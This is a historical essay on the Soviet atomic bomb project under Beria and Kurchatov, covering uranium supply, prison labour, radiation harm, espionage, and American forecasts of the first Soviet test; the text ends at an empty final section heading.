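# The Soviet Atomic Project under Beria as a Precedent for Authoritarian Technological Catch-Up

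## How did the Soviet Union get from a small wartime laboratory to a bomb in 1949?

The Soviet atomic project was the state program that built the country's first nuclear weapons. It began in September 1942 as a modest research effort and became the country's top priority after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. On 29 August 1949, its scientists tested a plutonium bomb, RDS-1, in Kazakhstan. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science, and Lavrentiy Beria, for years the head of the secret police, directed the whole project for Joseph Stalin. The project drew on a strong school of physics, prison labor, uranium from occupied Europe, and documents that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. That mixture has made it a standard example of catch-up, in which a lagging state closes the gap to a technology that a rival already has. It also now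 comes up in arguments about what an authoritarian government could do with stolen artificial intelligence.

### What a bomb requires

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can break in two and release energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain quantity, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself, and in a bomb it grows so fast that the material explodes.

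Very few materials can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. One is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically the same as the rest, so an enrichment plant has to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding the common form of uranium with neutrons, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the radioactive fuel. Either route requires a whole industry. Fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is therefore the bottleneck, and a state with a correct design still cannot build a bomb if it has no reactor or enrichment plant.

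The two basic designs differ in how they bring the material past the critical point. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. In a gun-type design, plutonium from a reactor would give off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start before the pieces had fully met. Plutonium therefore needs an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core from all sides. The United States used a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

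### Soviet physics before the war

Most of the project's leading scientists came from one school, the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute under Abram Ioffe. Ioffe opened a department of nuclear physics there in December 1932. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) recounts that people then regarded the subject as a theoretical exercise with no practical use. Half a year later Ioffe handed the department to Kurchatov, who was about thirty. Kurchatov also worked at the city's Radium Institute, which had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments. Soviet physicists also knew their Western colleagues well. Yulii Khariton, who later ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford.

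Leningrad's second advantage was Nikolay Semyonov's Institute of Chemical Physics, which specialized in chemical chain reactions, work for which Semyonov later won a Nobel Prize. Two of its members, Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich, began studying nuclear chain reactions as soon as news of fission arrived in 1939. Over the next two years they worked out the conditions for a controlled reaction and for an explosive one. In one of their last papers, they estimated the critical mass for a bomb at about 10 kilograms. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), they had started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same paper when they secretly advised the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than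 tons. The British committee that followed up their advice settled on 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms.

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, before the Soviet paper could be published, and the work nearly stopped. The estimate shows that Soviet physicists had reached the central idea from open literature. But they had no way to produce the 10 kilograms and did not yet have even a sample of plutonium to measure.

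### From Stalin's directive to the test

Research resumed on 28 September 1942, when Stalin signed a directive, drafted by Ioffe, ordering a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. Intelligence about foreign work had helped prompt the directive. Early in 1943 a second decree put Kurchatov in charge. He had been protecting naval ships from magnetic mines and doubted that a bomb project could contribute to the war. His new laboratory in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2, grew slowly because the country was fighting at Stalingrad and needed its engineers elsewhere.

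Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, held political responsibility for the project until the end of 1944, when Beria took it over and pushed it harder. The project was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had about a thousand people or fewer, roughly as many as Germany's unsuccessful one.

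Stalin expanded the project after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he created the Special Committee, a nine-member body under Beria whose only scientists were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The same decree set up the First Chief Directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. That spring the government founded a weapons laboratory at Sarov under Khariton. Because Soviet leaders wanted a result quickly, he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American implosion bomb, about which they had detailed intelligence. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun-type weapon if the enrichment plants had worked in time, but they delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

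The timing of the bomb therefore depended on plutonium production. The experimental reactor F-1 started up in Moscow in December 1946, according to Holloway, who describes Beria's visit to watch, though some accounts say October. F-1 proved that Soviet uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. The first production reactor started up in the Urals in June 1948 and soon broke down. Holloway recalls that its operators had to close it for a year, but this is probably a loose figure for all the delays combined, since the reactor also had to produce the plutonium for the core in the fourteen months before the test. The project produced its first plutonium metal in mid-1949 and tested the bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August.

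### Two timetables

The bomb was about two years late by Moscow's own plan, since Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet its deadlines, and it missed the next ones too. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported to President Truman that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress.

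The test came earlier than Americans expected. An Air Force weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. A CIA paper in Burr's (2009) document collection, dated three days before the announcement, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb had varied widely since 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, contains one of the earliest. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) collect many others, including those of General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the agency's analysts.

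| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck committee | Three or four years for other nations to overcome the American lead | Franck and colleagues |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | Gordin |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps six years | Gordin |
| November 1945 | Irving Langmuir, chemist | Three years | Houghton |
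| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | Gordin |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years, so about 1951 | Gordin |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |
| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Steury |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 | Gordin |
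| July 1948 | CIA, to Truman | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | CIA |

Only some American scientists had correctly predicted how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. After Truman's announcement, Time quoted the chemist Harold Urey as saying on their behalf, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." Compton had been wrong, and so had J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, who wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would have no bomb "for a long time to come" and later called this a bad guess.

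Forecasters disagreed about which part of building a bomb was hard. Physicists who had worked with Soviet colleagues in the 1920s and 1930s thought them fully able to repeat the science, especially now that Hiroshima had shown that a bomb worked. Groves, an engineer, thought the real secret lay in the factories. In June 1945 he heard the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium works at Hanford, tell a government committee that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. That estimate was nearly right, since Soviet plants produced their first plutonium metal a little under four years after the crash program began. Groves went much further in a magazine article of June 1948, writing that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them the complete blueprints in August 1945.

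Groves was also confident because he secretly controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, by Gordin's figure, through an Anglo-American purchasing trust. Most outside forecasters did not know this, which helps to explain why people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. But prospectors had barely looked for uranium before the war, and the poor ores common in many countries could be used at greater cost. In June 1945, the Franck committee had already refused to assume that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land would lack uranium.

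CIA analysts made the same mistake with better evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only use for calcium that pure on such a scale was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted reserve figures based on prewar geology and concluded that known Soviet ore reserves could not support a program of that size. In 1949 they also had signs of a finished plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. In an estimate held at the National Security Archive, they said that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

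Steury also blames the analysts' habit of measuring Soviet progress by American experience, which left out espionage, captured German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The dates make this criticism less convincing. In June 1947 the analysts' worst case assumed that the Soviets had just started a small pilot reactor and would move at the American pace, which gave January 1950. The Americans had taken 31 months from first reactor to first test. The Soviets took 32, but their first reactor had started in December 1946. With that starting date, the worst case would have pointed almost exactly to August 1949. The larger error was to treat that case as a remote limit while the official best guess stayed at 1953. The comparison also matters for catch-up more generally, because the Soviets, despite all the advantages of following, moved through this industrial stage no faster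 than the Americans had.

Forecasters agreed less than they seemed to. Gordin points out that few of them specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and that the estimate was "five years" in 1945 and still "five years" in 1948. He does not credit the physicists with the better analysis. Groves had named the obstacles that slowed the project most, a shortage of uranium and a ruined industrial base. In Gordin's reading, Groves left out Stalin's power to force the whole economy toward one goal.

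### How the Soviet side became known

For four decades outsiders could say little about how the project had worked. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) was the first attempt at a comprehensive history. He wrote it after the Soviet Union began to open up in the late 1980s, when he could visit Sarov and interview Khariton and other veterans. Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* (1995) is a narrative history of the hydrogen bomb, but much of it covers Soviet espionage and RDS-1. Both books appeared before the main release of documents. President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission to declassify the project's records only after Holloway had published. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the new material would change some things in his book but not the fundamental story.

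The later releases mostly added detail that interviews could not supply. Historians now have Kurchatov's written assessments of the intelligence he received and official figures for the project's workforce. Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, used documents from 1939 to 1949 to trace the origins of the physical ideas behind the weapon. The main work on the factories is *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* by Arkadii Kruglov, who spent many years in the Soviet nuclear industry. In a review with the same title, Holloway (2004) calls it the most comprehensive single account, with details on the production reactor's troubled start and the harm that haste did to workers and the environment. Many of these authors are insiders, and their accounts reflect their loyalties. Kruglov never asks whether the hurry was necessary. Goncharov worked at the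 Sarov weapons center and Ryabev at the atomic ministry, and they present the bomb as a step toward global peace. Shamberg complains of the opposite slant in other Russian publications of the 1990s, which credited the bomb to intelligence officers instead of the scientists and engineers.

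## What did Beria's command and forced labor contribute, and at what cost?

### The chain of command

Stalin's decree of August 1945, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945), placed the project outside the ordinary structure of government. The Special Committee could give binding orders to other agencies and had its own account at the State Bank. The First Chief Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and nobody could interfere in its work or ask about it without permission from the State Defense Committee, the wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired. The head of Gosplan, the state planning agency, sat on the Special Committee and had to set up an office at Gosplan to meet its needs. The decree also gave Beria control of all intelligence work on atomic bombs.

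Boris Vannikov, until then the minister of munitions, ran the First Chief Directorate. His first deputy was Avraami Zavenyagin, a metallurgist and a general in the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry (renamed the MVD in 1946). A technical council of eleven men, eight of them scientists, reviewed plans before they went to the Special Committee. A 1946 resolution, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, required several ministers to report monthly to the committee on their work for the weapons laboratory. Each plant also had a secret police officer, officially titled "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and watched the staff.

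In January 1946, Stalin ordered work on a "Russian scale". According to Kurchatov's record, *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin* (1946), Stalin told him not to look for cheap ways and to work quickly and crudely, since all great inventions had been crude at first. Stalin also wanted to reward the scientists. He said the state had suffered much but could still let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. At the same meeting, someone questioned whether Ioffe, Kapitsa and two other leading physicists were really working for the good of the country.

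### Finding the uranium

In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the project's uranium would come from. Kurchatov wanted 200 metric tons of the metal, 50 for the experimental reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. He had started with 700 grams of powder, according to the biologist Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. At the end of 1944 the Soviet uranium industry employed 500 people, and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths in Central Asia. In December 1944 Stalin handed uranium mining to the NKVD, which also ran the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labor camps. In 1945 the NKVD combined the Central Asian mines and mills into one enterprise, Combine No. 6.

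Groves used the military as well as the purchasing trust to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. On his orders, American bombers destroyed a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory that was about to pass into the Soviet zone, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

They missed about 100 tons of oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, which Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, tracked down in 1945. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) traces the oxide to Congolese ore that reached Germany after it occupied Belgium. Kurchatov told Khariton that the find had saved a year on the first reactor. His estimate is plausible, because by the end of 1946 Soviet mines had supplied less than half of what the reactor needed.

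The search took scientists away from their laboratories. About 40 of them went to Germany when Laboratory No. 2 had a staff of under 100, according to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. The Soviets also brought about 200 German specialists back to the Soviet Union. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, became a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors, and he was the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honor after the 1949 test. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets could have built the bomb without German help, but that the help sped up their work.

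The longer-term supply came from the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The Soviets signed an agreement with Czechoslovakia in November 1945 for ore from the old mines at Jáchymov. In 1946 they found much larger deposits on the German side, which a Soviet-owned company called Wismut mined. Ore from both places contained about 0.15 percent uranium, at least twice as much as Soviet ore. The table gives output in metric tons of uranium, using figures from Ichikawa, Medvedev, Wismut's published company history, and *Wismut region, Germany*, a short account of the mines and their effects.

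| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | About 3 | None | – | – |
| 1946 | 39 | 17 | 14.5 | 101 |
| 1947 | At least 25 | 145 | – | – |
| 1948 | At least 50 | – | – | – |
| 1949 | – | – | 84 | – |
| 1950 | At most 450 | Over 1,000 | – | 2,081 |

Some of these numbers are estimates. The Soviet figures for 1945, 1947 and 1948 cover only Combine No. 6 and are converted from Medvedev's figures for concentrate. The 2,081 tons for 1950 is almost certainly the total for the whole bloc, although Ichikawa lists it under Soviet mining. Combine No. 6 processed a little over 600,000 tons of ore that year, about 80 percent of the Soviet total. At a grade of 0.06 percent, all the ore mined in the country would have contained only about 450 tons of uranium.

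Most of the uranium in the first production reactor, which made the plutonium for RDS-1, came from outside the Soviet Union. Groves's uranium blockade failed partly because he had not secured the Erzgebirge, and partly because the Soviets were willing to mine ore that no business would have mined. In 1947 Combine No. 6 processed 176,000 tons of rock to get 25 tons of metal. Uranium was scarce in the first two years, but after that the main effect of the blockade was to increase the labor needed to produce each ton.

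### Who did the work

According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory and the plants. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 at its peak in 1944. But by 1951 the Soviet project was an arms industry already building its second set of plants, and the effort behind RDS-1 was smaller. Ichikawa puts the First Chief Directorate's own staff at about 42,000 in April 1947 and 55,000 at the end of 1948, apparently excluding the prisoners and soldiers who did the building and the miners in Germany.

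Estimates of how many of these people were prisoners have fallen sharply. Medvedev wrote of "millions of prisoners" in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Cochran and Norris, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeated a report that 70,000 inmates had built the plutonium complex in the Urals. Medvedev's later article, which uses camp records, gives far lower numbers.

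| Site | Purpose | Date | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium | August 1945 | 2,295 |
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium | 1950 | 7,210 |
| Chelyabinsk-40, Urals | Plutonium | End of 1947 | 20,376 |
| Sarov | Weapons laboratory | End of 1947 | Over 10,000 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Enrichment | August 1949 | 10,000 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Enrichment | 1950–51 | Over 18,000 |
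| Krasnoyarsk-26, Siberia | Plutonium | January 1953 | 27,314 |

These counts suggest that the main sites held about 50,000 prisoners around the time of the first test. By 1951, another 30,000 were in a camp system near Magadan, in the far northeast, but they also mined gold, coal, nickel and cobalt. Even if all of them are included, prisoners were roughly one in seven of the 1951 workforce. Including the Siberian sites and the Czech mines would raise that share somewhat.

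Many of the others were not free either. In 1948, 45,000 prisoners and soldiers were building Chelyabinsk-40. The soldiers served in MVD construction battalions, and many had been prisoners of war in Germany, which made them suspect at home. One of them, Anatoly Vyshimirsky, remembered that "our conditions differed little from the labour camps". At Combine No. 6, the 18,000 workers in 1950 included several thousand deported Crimean Tatars and Moldavians. The Moldavians had had the right to go home since 1948, but because they knew where the mines were, officials kept them there.

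It is harder to tell whether the German miners were forced to work. Wismut counts around 200,000 employees in 1950–51, while an unevaluated CIA report, *Number of Wismut A.G. Employees in 1950 and Total Production Value* (1951), gives 242,000. Medvedev writes that prisoners of war and interned Germans, nearly 50,000 of them in 1948, were the main workforce in the East German and Czech mines. Other accounts say that the East German mines used drafted civilians instead of prisoners, and that the draft ended in 1949. So by 1950 most Wismut workers were probably paid employees, working under very strict security.

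Prisoners were most useful to Beria as builders. They put up reactor halls, chemical works and the building in Moscow that housed F-1. Medvedev argues that this mobile reserve of labor was the main reason for the project's speed. The history of the Gulag partly supports this, but also gives reason to doubt it. Khlevnyuk writes in *The Economy of the Gulag* that forced labor let the state concentrate workers quickly in any location without considering casualties. But it also encouraged officials to start projects without proper plans and then abandon them. An inspection in early 1940 found that the camps were using their excavators at 40 percent of capacity and their tractors at 11 percent, because managers found it easier to rely on manual labor.

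Khlevnyuk's evidence comes from prewar canals, railways and logging. The atomic project avoided some of this waste because it had first claim on equipment and the NKVD picked miners, chemists and mechanics from other camps for the uranium works. But a history of Sarov records that prisoners freed in 1948, whom the managers hoped to keep as civilian workers, worked poorly and said openly that they did not want to stay in prison after serving their time.

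### Exile and radiation

Prisoners who knew where a secret site was risked being confined again after their release. On 30 August 1948 the authorities at Sarov freed 2,292 people under an amnesty for those with short sentences. That December the MVD ordered 2,000 of them to a special camp in the Magadan region. In the fall of 1949 ships carried more than 5,000 people from the atomic sites to the same region. One of them, I. P. Samokhvalov, had been arrested for "anti-Sovietism" as a schoolboy of 15 and had already served his sentence. Another was a construction soldier's wife with a three-month-old baby. In January 1952 the region held 10,348 such people, who worked under guard on three-year contracts. The authorities began to release them only in 1954, after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest.

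Secrecy and haste also exposed people to radiation. In 1951, workers at the Chelyabinsk-40 chemical plant, which extracted plutonium from reactor fuel, received an average of 113 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The current limit for American nuclear workers is 5 rem a year. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the complex was establishing plutonium production. That total excludes the prisoners and soldiers, who had no dosimeters. One doctor, Angelina Guskova, recalled treating 13 prisoners in 1951 who had dug a trench beside the chemical plant. Three had acute radiation sickness, one of whom had received a fatal dose.

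The uranium shortage led directly to the worst known episode at the reactor. By January 1949 the aluminum fuel tubes had corroded and were leaking water into the graphite, and the operators shut the reactor down. They could have dropped the fuel into the cooling pool below, as designed, but this would have damaged many uranium blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov decided to save the fuel. Over 39 days, workers pulled 39,000 highly radioactive blocks up into the reactor hall and sorted them by hand. The chief engineer, Yefim Slavsky, recalled that all the men at the site took part, as did thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went in first and inspected blocks himself. Medvedev is certain that this work had more victims than the Chernobyl cleanup, but nobody recorded the prisoners' doses, so his claim cannot be checked.

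The chemical plant poured its liquid waste into the Techa River, and people downstream kept drinking the water and giving it to their animals because nobody told them it was contaminated. According to later official reports, 124,000 people were exposed, 28,000 of them received high doses of up to 170 rem, and there were 935 cases of radiation sickness. The government moved about 8,000 people away from the river, but only in 1955.

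In East Germany, Wismut mined uranium without special measures against radiation and severely polluted the air, water and soil of a densely populated area, according to *Environmental policy in uranium ore mining at SAG/SDAG Wismut in the GDR* (Loewe-Hannatzsch, 2020). Guskova visited in 1957 and found cramped, badly ventilated tunnels. About 80 percent of the miners' silicosis, a lung disease caused by rock dust, had begun in 1949–51, when managers pushed for higher output at the expense of working conditions.

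### Fear as a management tool

The first serious complaint about Beria came from Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, who wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was the wrong man for the job. Beria knew no physics, and Kapitsa compared him to a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. In a postscript, Kapitsa asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, saying it was useful advice and not a denunciation. Kapitsa left the project and was removed as director of his institute the next year, but he was not arrested.

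Several stories that Holloway collected support Kapitsa's point. When F-1 started up, Beria said, "Is that it?" and asked how he could be sure it was working. At the plutonium plant he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that the metal he was shown was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. After the 1949 test he drove to a physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same. Beria distrusted his scientists much as he distrusted his spies, and he could not judge their work.

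Nobody has found the list of punishments that Beria supposedly drew up in case the test failed and then used to hand out honors, with the highest award for those he would have shot. Holloway does not believe the list existed, but he thinks this well-known story shows how the scientists understood their position. They were in real danger. A secret police officer once told Khariton at a banquet how many letters he received denouncing him, and added that he believed none of them. Khariton was Jewish and had studied in Cambridge, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother was in Jerusalem. Beria protected him and other Jewish scientists because they were useful.

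Decades later, Khariton described Beria as the personification of evil in modern Russian history, but also as a first-class administrator who could carry a job through to completion. By then Beria was long dead and disgraced, so Khariton had no reason to flatter him. Khariton's judgment also fits what happened under Molotov. In late 1944, according to Cochran and Norris, Kurchatov complained to Beria about Molotov's incompetence and the desperate need for uranium.

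The praise is for Beria's energy and his power to get what the project needed, but there is little evidence that fear itself made the physicists work faster. They missed their deadlines anyway, and many had other reasons to work hard, including the American monopoly on the bomb and the rewards Stalin had promised. Some could also refuse to join, as Andrei Sakharov, later a designer of the hydrogen bomb, did more than once before he took part. Fear probably did more to keep people silent, and it gave the scientists another reason to prefer a design that had already worked.

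### The American and British projects

Neither the United States nor Britain used prison labor on this scale or threatened its physicists with execution. Britain tested its first bomb, also a plutonium implosion device, in October 1952. The table measures each project's time from when its government committed in earnest to building the bomb.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
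| Full effort begins | September 1942 | August 1945 | January 1947 |
| First production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 | October 1950 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
| Start to test | 34 months | 48 months | 69 months |

The American project was the fastest, even though it had to find out whether a bomb was possible at all, so coercion was not necessary for speed. The British project was the slowest, but it differed from the Soviet one in more than the absence of Beria's methods. It was much smaller and had to compete with postwar rebuilding for workers and materials. The Soviet government gave the bomb priority over almost everything else, as the American government had done during the war. Shamberg credits the planned economy, in which leaders could direct hundreds of institutes and factories to one task, and that power did not depend on the camps.

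The closest comparison is between the two countries' plutonium works. DuPont had about 45,000 construction workers at Hanford at the peak in 1944, almost the same number as the prisoners and soldiers at Chelyabinsk-40 four years later. DuPont recruited workers with high wages, in a rich country that the war had not damaged. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people and could not have offered similar pay and housing without taking even more from the rest of the economy. Forced labor allowed a poor state to build on an American scale, and it probably saved time. But much of the delay came from problems that extra builders could not solve, such as the shortage of uranium and the corroded tubes.

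Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain also shared in the uranium that the purchasing trust controlled, and some of its physicists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb. They brought home knowledge that the Soviets had to get from spies or work out for themselves. Britain still took almost two years longer from start to test, so good information did not make up for its small industrial effort.

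## What did the spies deliver, and how much time did it save?

### The spies and their material

Soviet intelligence had sources in the atomic programs of Britain, Canada and the United States. The table lists six of them, including the four now known to have worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

| Spy | Position | Main period | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | 1941 | The MAUD report on whether a bomb was possible |
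| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in Britain and at Los Alamos | 1941–49 | Uranium separation, plutonium, the implosion bomb, early hydrogen bomb ideas |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | 1944–45 | Implosion, uranium separation |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | 1944–45 | Parts of the implosion mechanism |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | 1945 | Reactor research, tiny samples of uranium |
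| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | 1944–46 | Unknown, possibly the bomb's firing circuits |

The MAUD committee, which had followed up Peierls and Frisch's advice, concluded in July 1941 that Britain could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in two or three years. Cairncross passed the committee's report to Soviet intelligence in London. It reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month President Roosevelt heard its conclusions.

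Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, delivered the most. He came to the United States with a British team in late 1943. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr writes in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020) that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. *A review of Atomic* quotes an April 1945 cable in which Moscow told its New York station that one of Fuchs's reports was "of great value". The report covered the nuclear explosive, the way to set it off, and a method of separating uranium.

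Fuchs and Hall both reported the most useful fact, that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb and needed implosion. Los Alamos had learned this only in 1944, when it had to give up its plutonium gun. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so the news was "totally new to them", as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Historians disagree about how much else the two men supplied. In a lecture published by the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin said that they gave only the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas. Holloway thinks that Fuchs sent a rather detailed description of the bomb, which fits better with Khariton's decision to copy it.

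*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) first publicly identified Seborer as a spy, using FBI files. His contact, a New York lawyer, told an FBI informant in 1955 that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 Soviet intelligence message described Seborer's group as one that "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have reported to Soviet military intelligence before the group existed. Carr found that Seborer worked on the firing circuit for the detonators and had only a limited view of the project. His case therefore adds little evidence that espionage saved time.

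### What the United States published

Soviet engineers could read much of what they needed in an official American book. On 12 August 1945, before Japan had surrendered, the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves allowed it to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets learned from the report and other open sources how many plants to build, what order to run the processes in, and what factory workers had to know.

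By the end of 1945 Soviet presses had printed tens of thousands of copies of the Smyth Report in translation, according to *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish's account of a 1996 reunion of Soviet atomic veterans. Most of the project's engineers could not see the spies' documents, so they used the report as a textbook. It is unclear how much time this saved, as the historian Barton Bernstein points out in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. But some of the credit that popular accounts give to spies must go to the report, because it covered the industrial side of the work, where the Soviets lost the most time.

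The Soviets also learned from American secrecy. During the war the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals carried no responses to his article on fission and had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

### How Moscow handled the intelligence

At first the Soviet leadership made no use of the MAUD report. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a bomb that would take years to build could not help. Beria also suspected a trap, because Cairncross belonged to a group of British agents, later known as the Cambridge Five, whose information seemed too good to be true. Kurchatov saw the report only in the fall of 1942, about a year after it arrived. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

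By mid-1943 Kurchatov had received 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium, according to Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Detailed information on plutonium had arrived in the first half of that year, and Reed and Kramish write that plutonium soon became the project's preferred route to a bomb. This choice mattered because the enrichment plants were not ready in time for the first bomb. Kurchatov also learned later from intelligence that some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, a problem that had surprised the Americans at Hanford. The first Soviet production reactor had enough spare capacity to overcome it.

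Only Beria and Kurchatov had access to all the intelligence. Heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read some of it after signing a promise not to pass it on. Kruglov names Khariton, Kikoin and several others as well informed. But Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. Some admired his scientific intuition, and others assumed that a second secret group was working on the same problems.

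Beria still feared disinformation, so he had laboratories check the stolen results repeatedly, with separate teams working in parallel. He also kept some of the German specialists apart from the Soviet scientists in case the main project failed. Gordin puts the most relevant stolen material at about 1,000 pages. It was in English, often incomplete and sometimes badly out of date, and none of it showed how large the factories had to be.

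This secrecy makes the scientists' later testimony hard to use. Many of them sincerely believed they had built the bomb without foreign help, and the revelations of the late 1980s shocked them. Several speakers at the 1996 reunion still said they had not benefited from intelligence, but Reed and Kramish question whether they could have known.

### What the spies could not steal

The documents conveyed little tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled scientific intelligence in London during the war, said at the reunion that stealing the details of fuel processing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication had been virtually impossible, even though the Soviets had contacts at the American plants.

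The chemist Liya Sokhina said that the process for extracting plutonium at Chelyabinsk-40 was supposed to purify it by a factor of a million but achieved a factor of only 860. The chemists had to redevelop the whole process with university laboratory equipment. Plutonium dust caught fire and settled on the rafters, and Sokhina swept it up with a broom. Only 40 percent of the plutonium metal made it through fabrication. She said that American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped, but Soviet scientists still had to do the dangerous work of making the plutonium.

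### Estimates of the time saved

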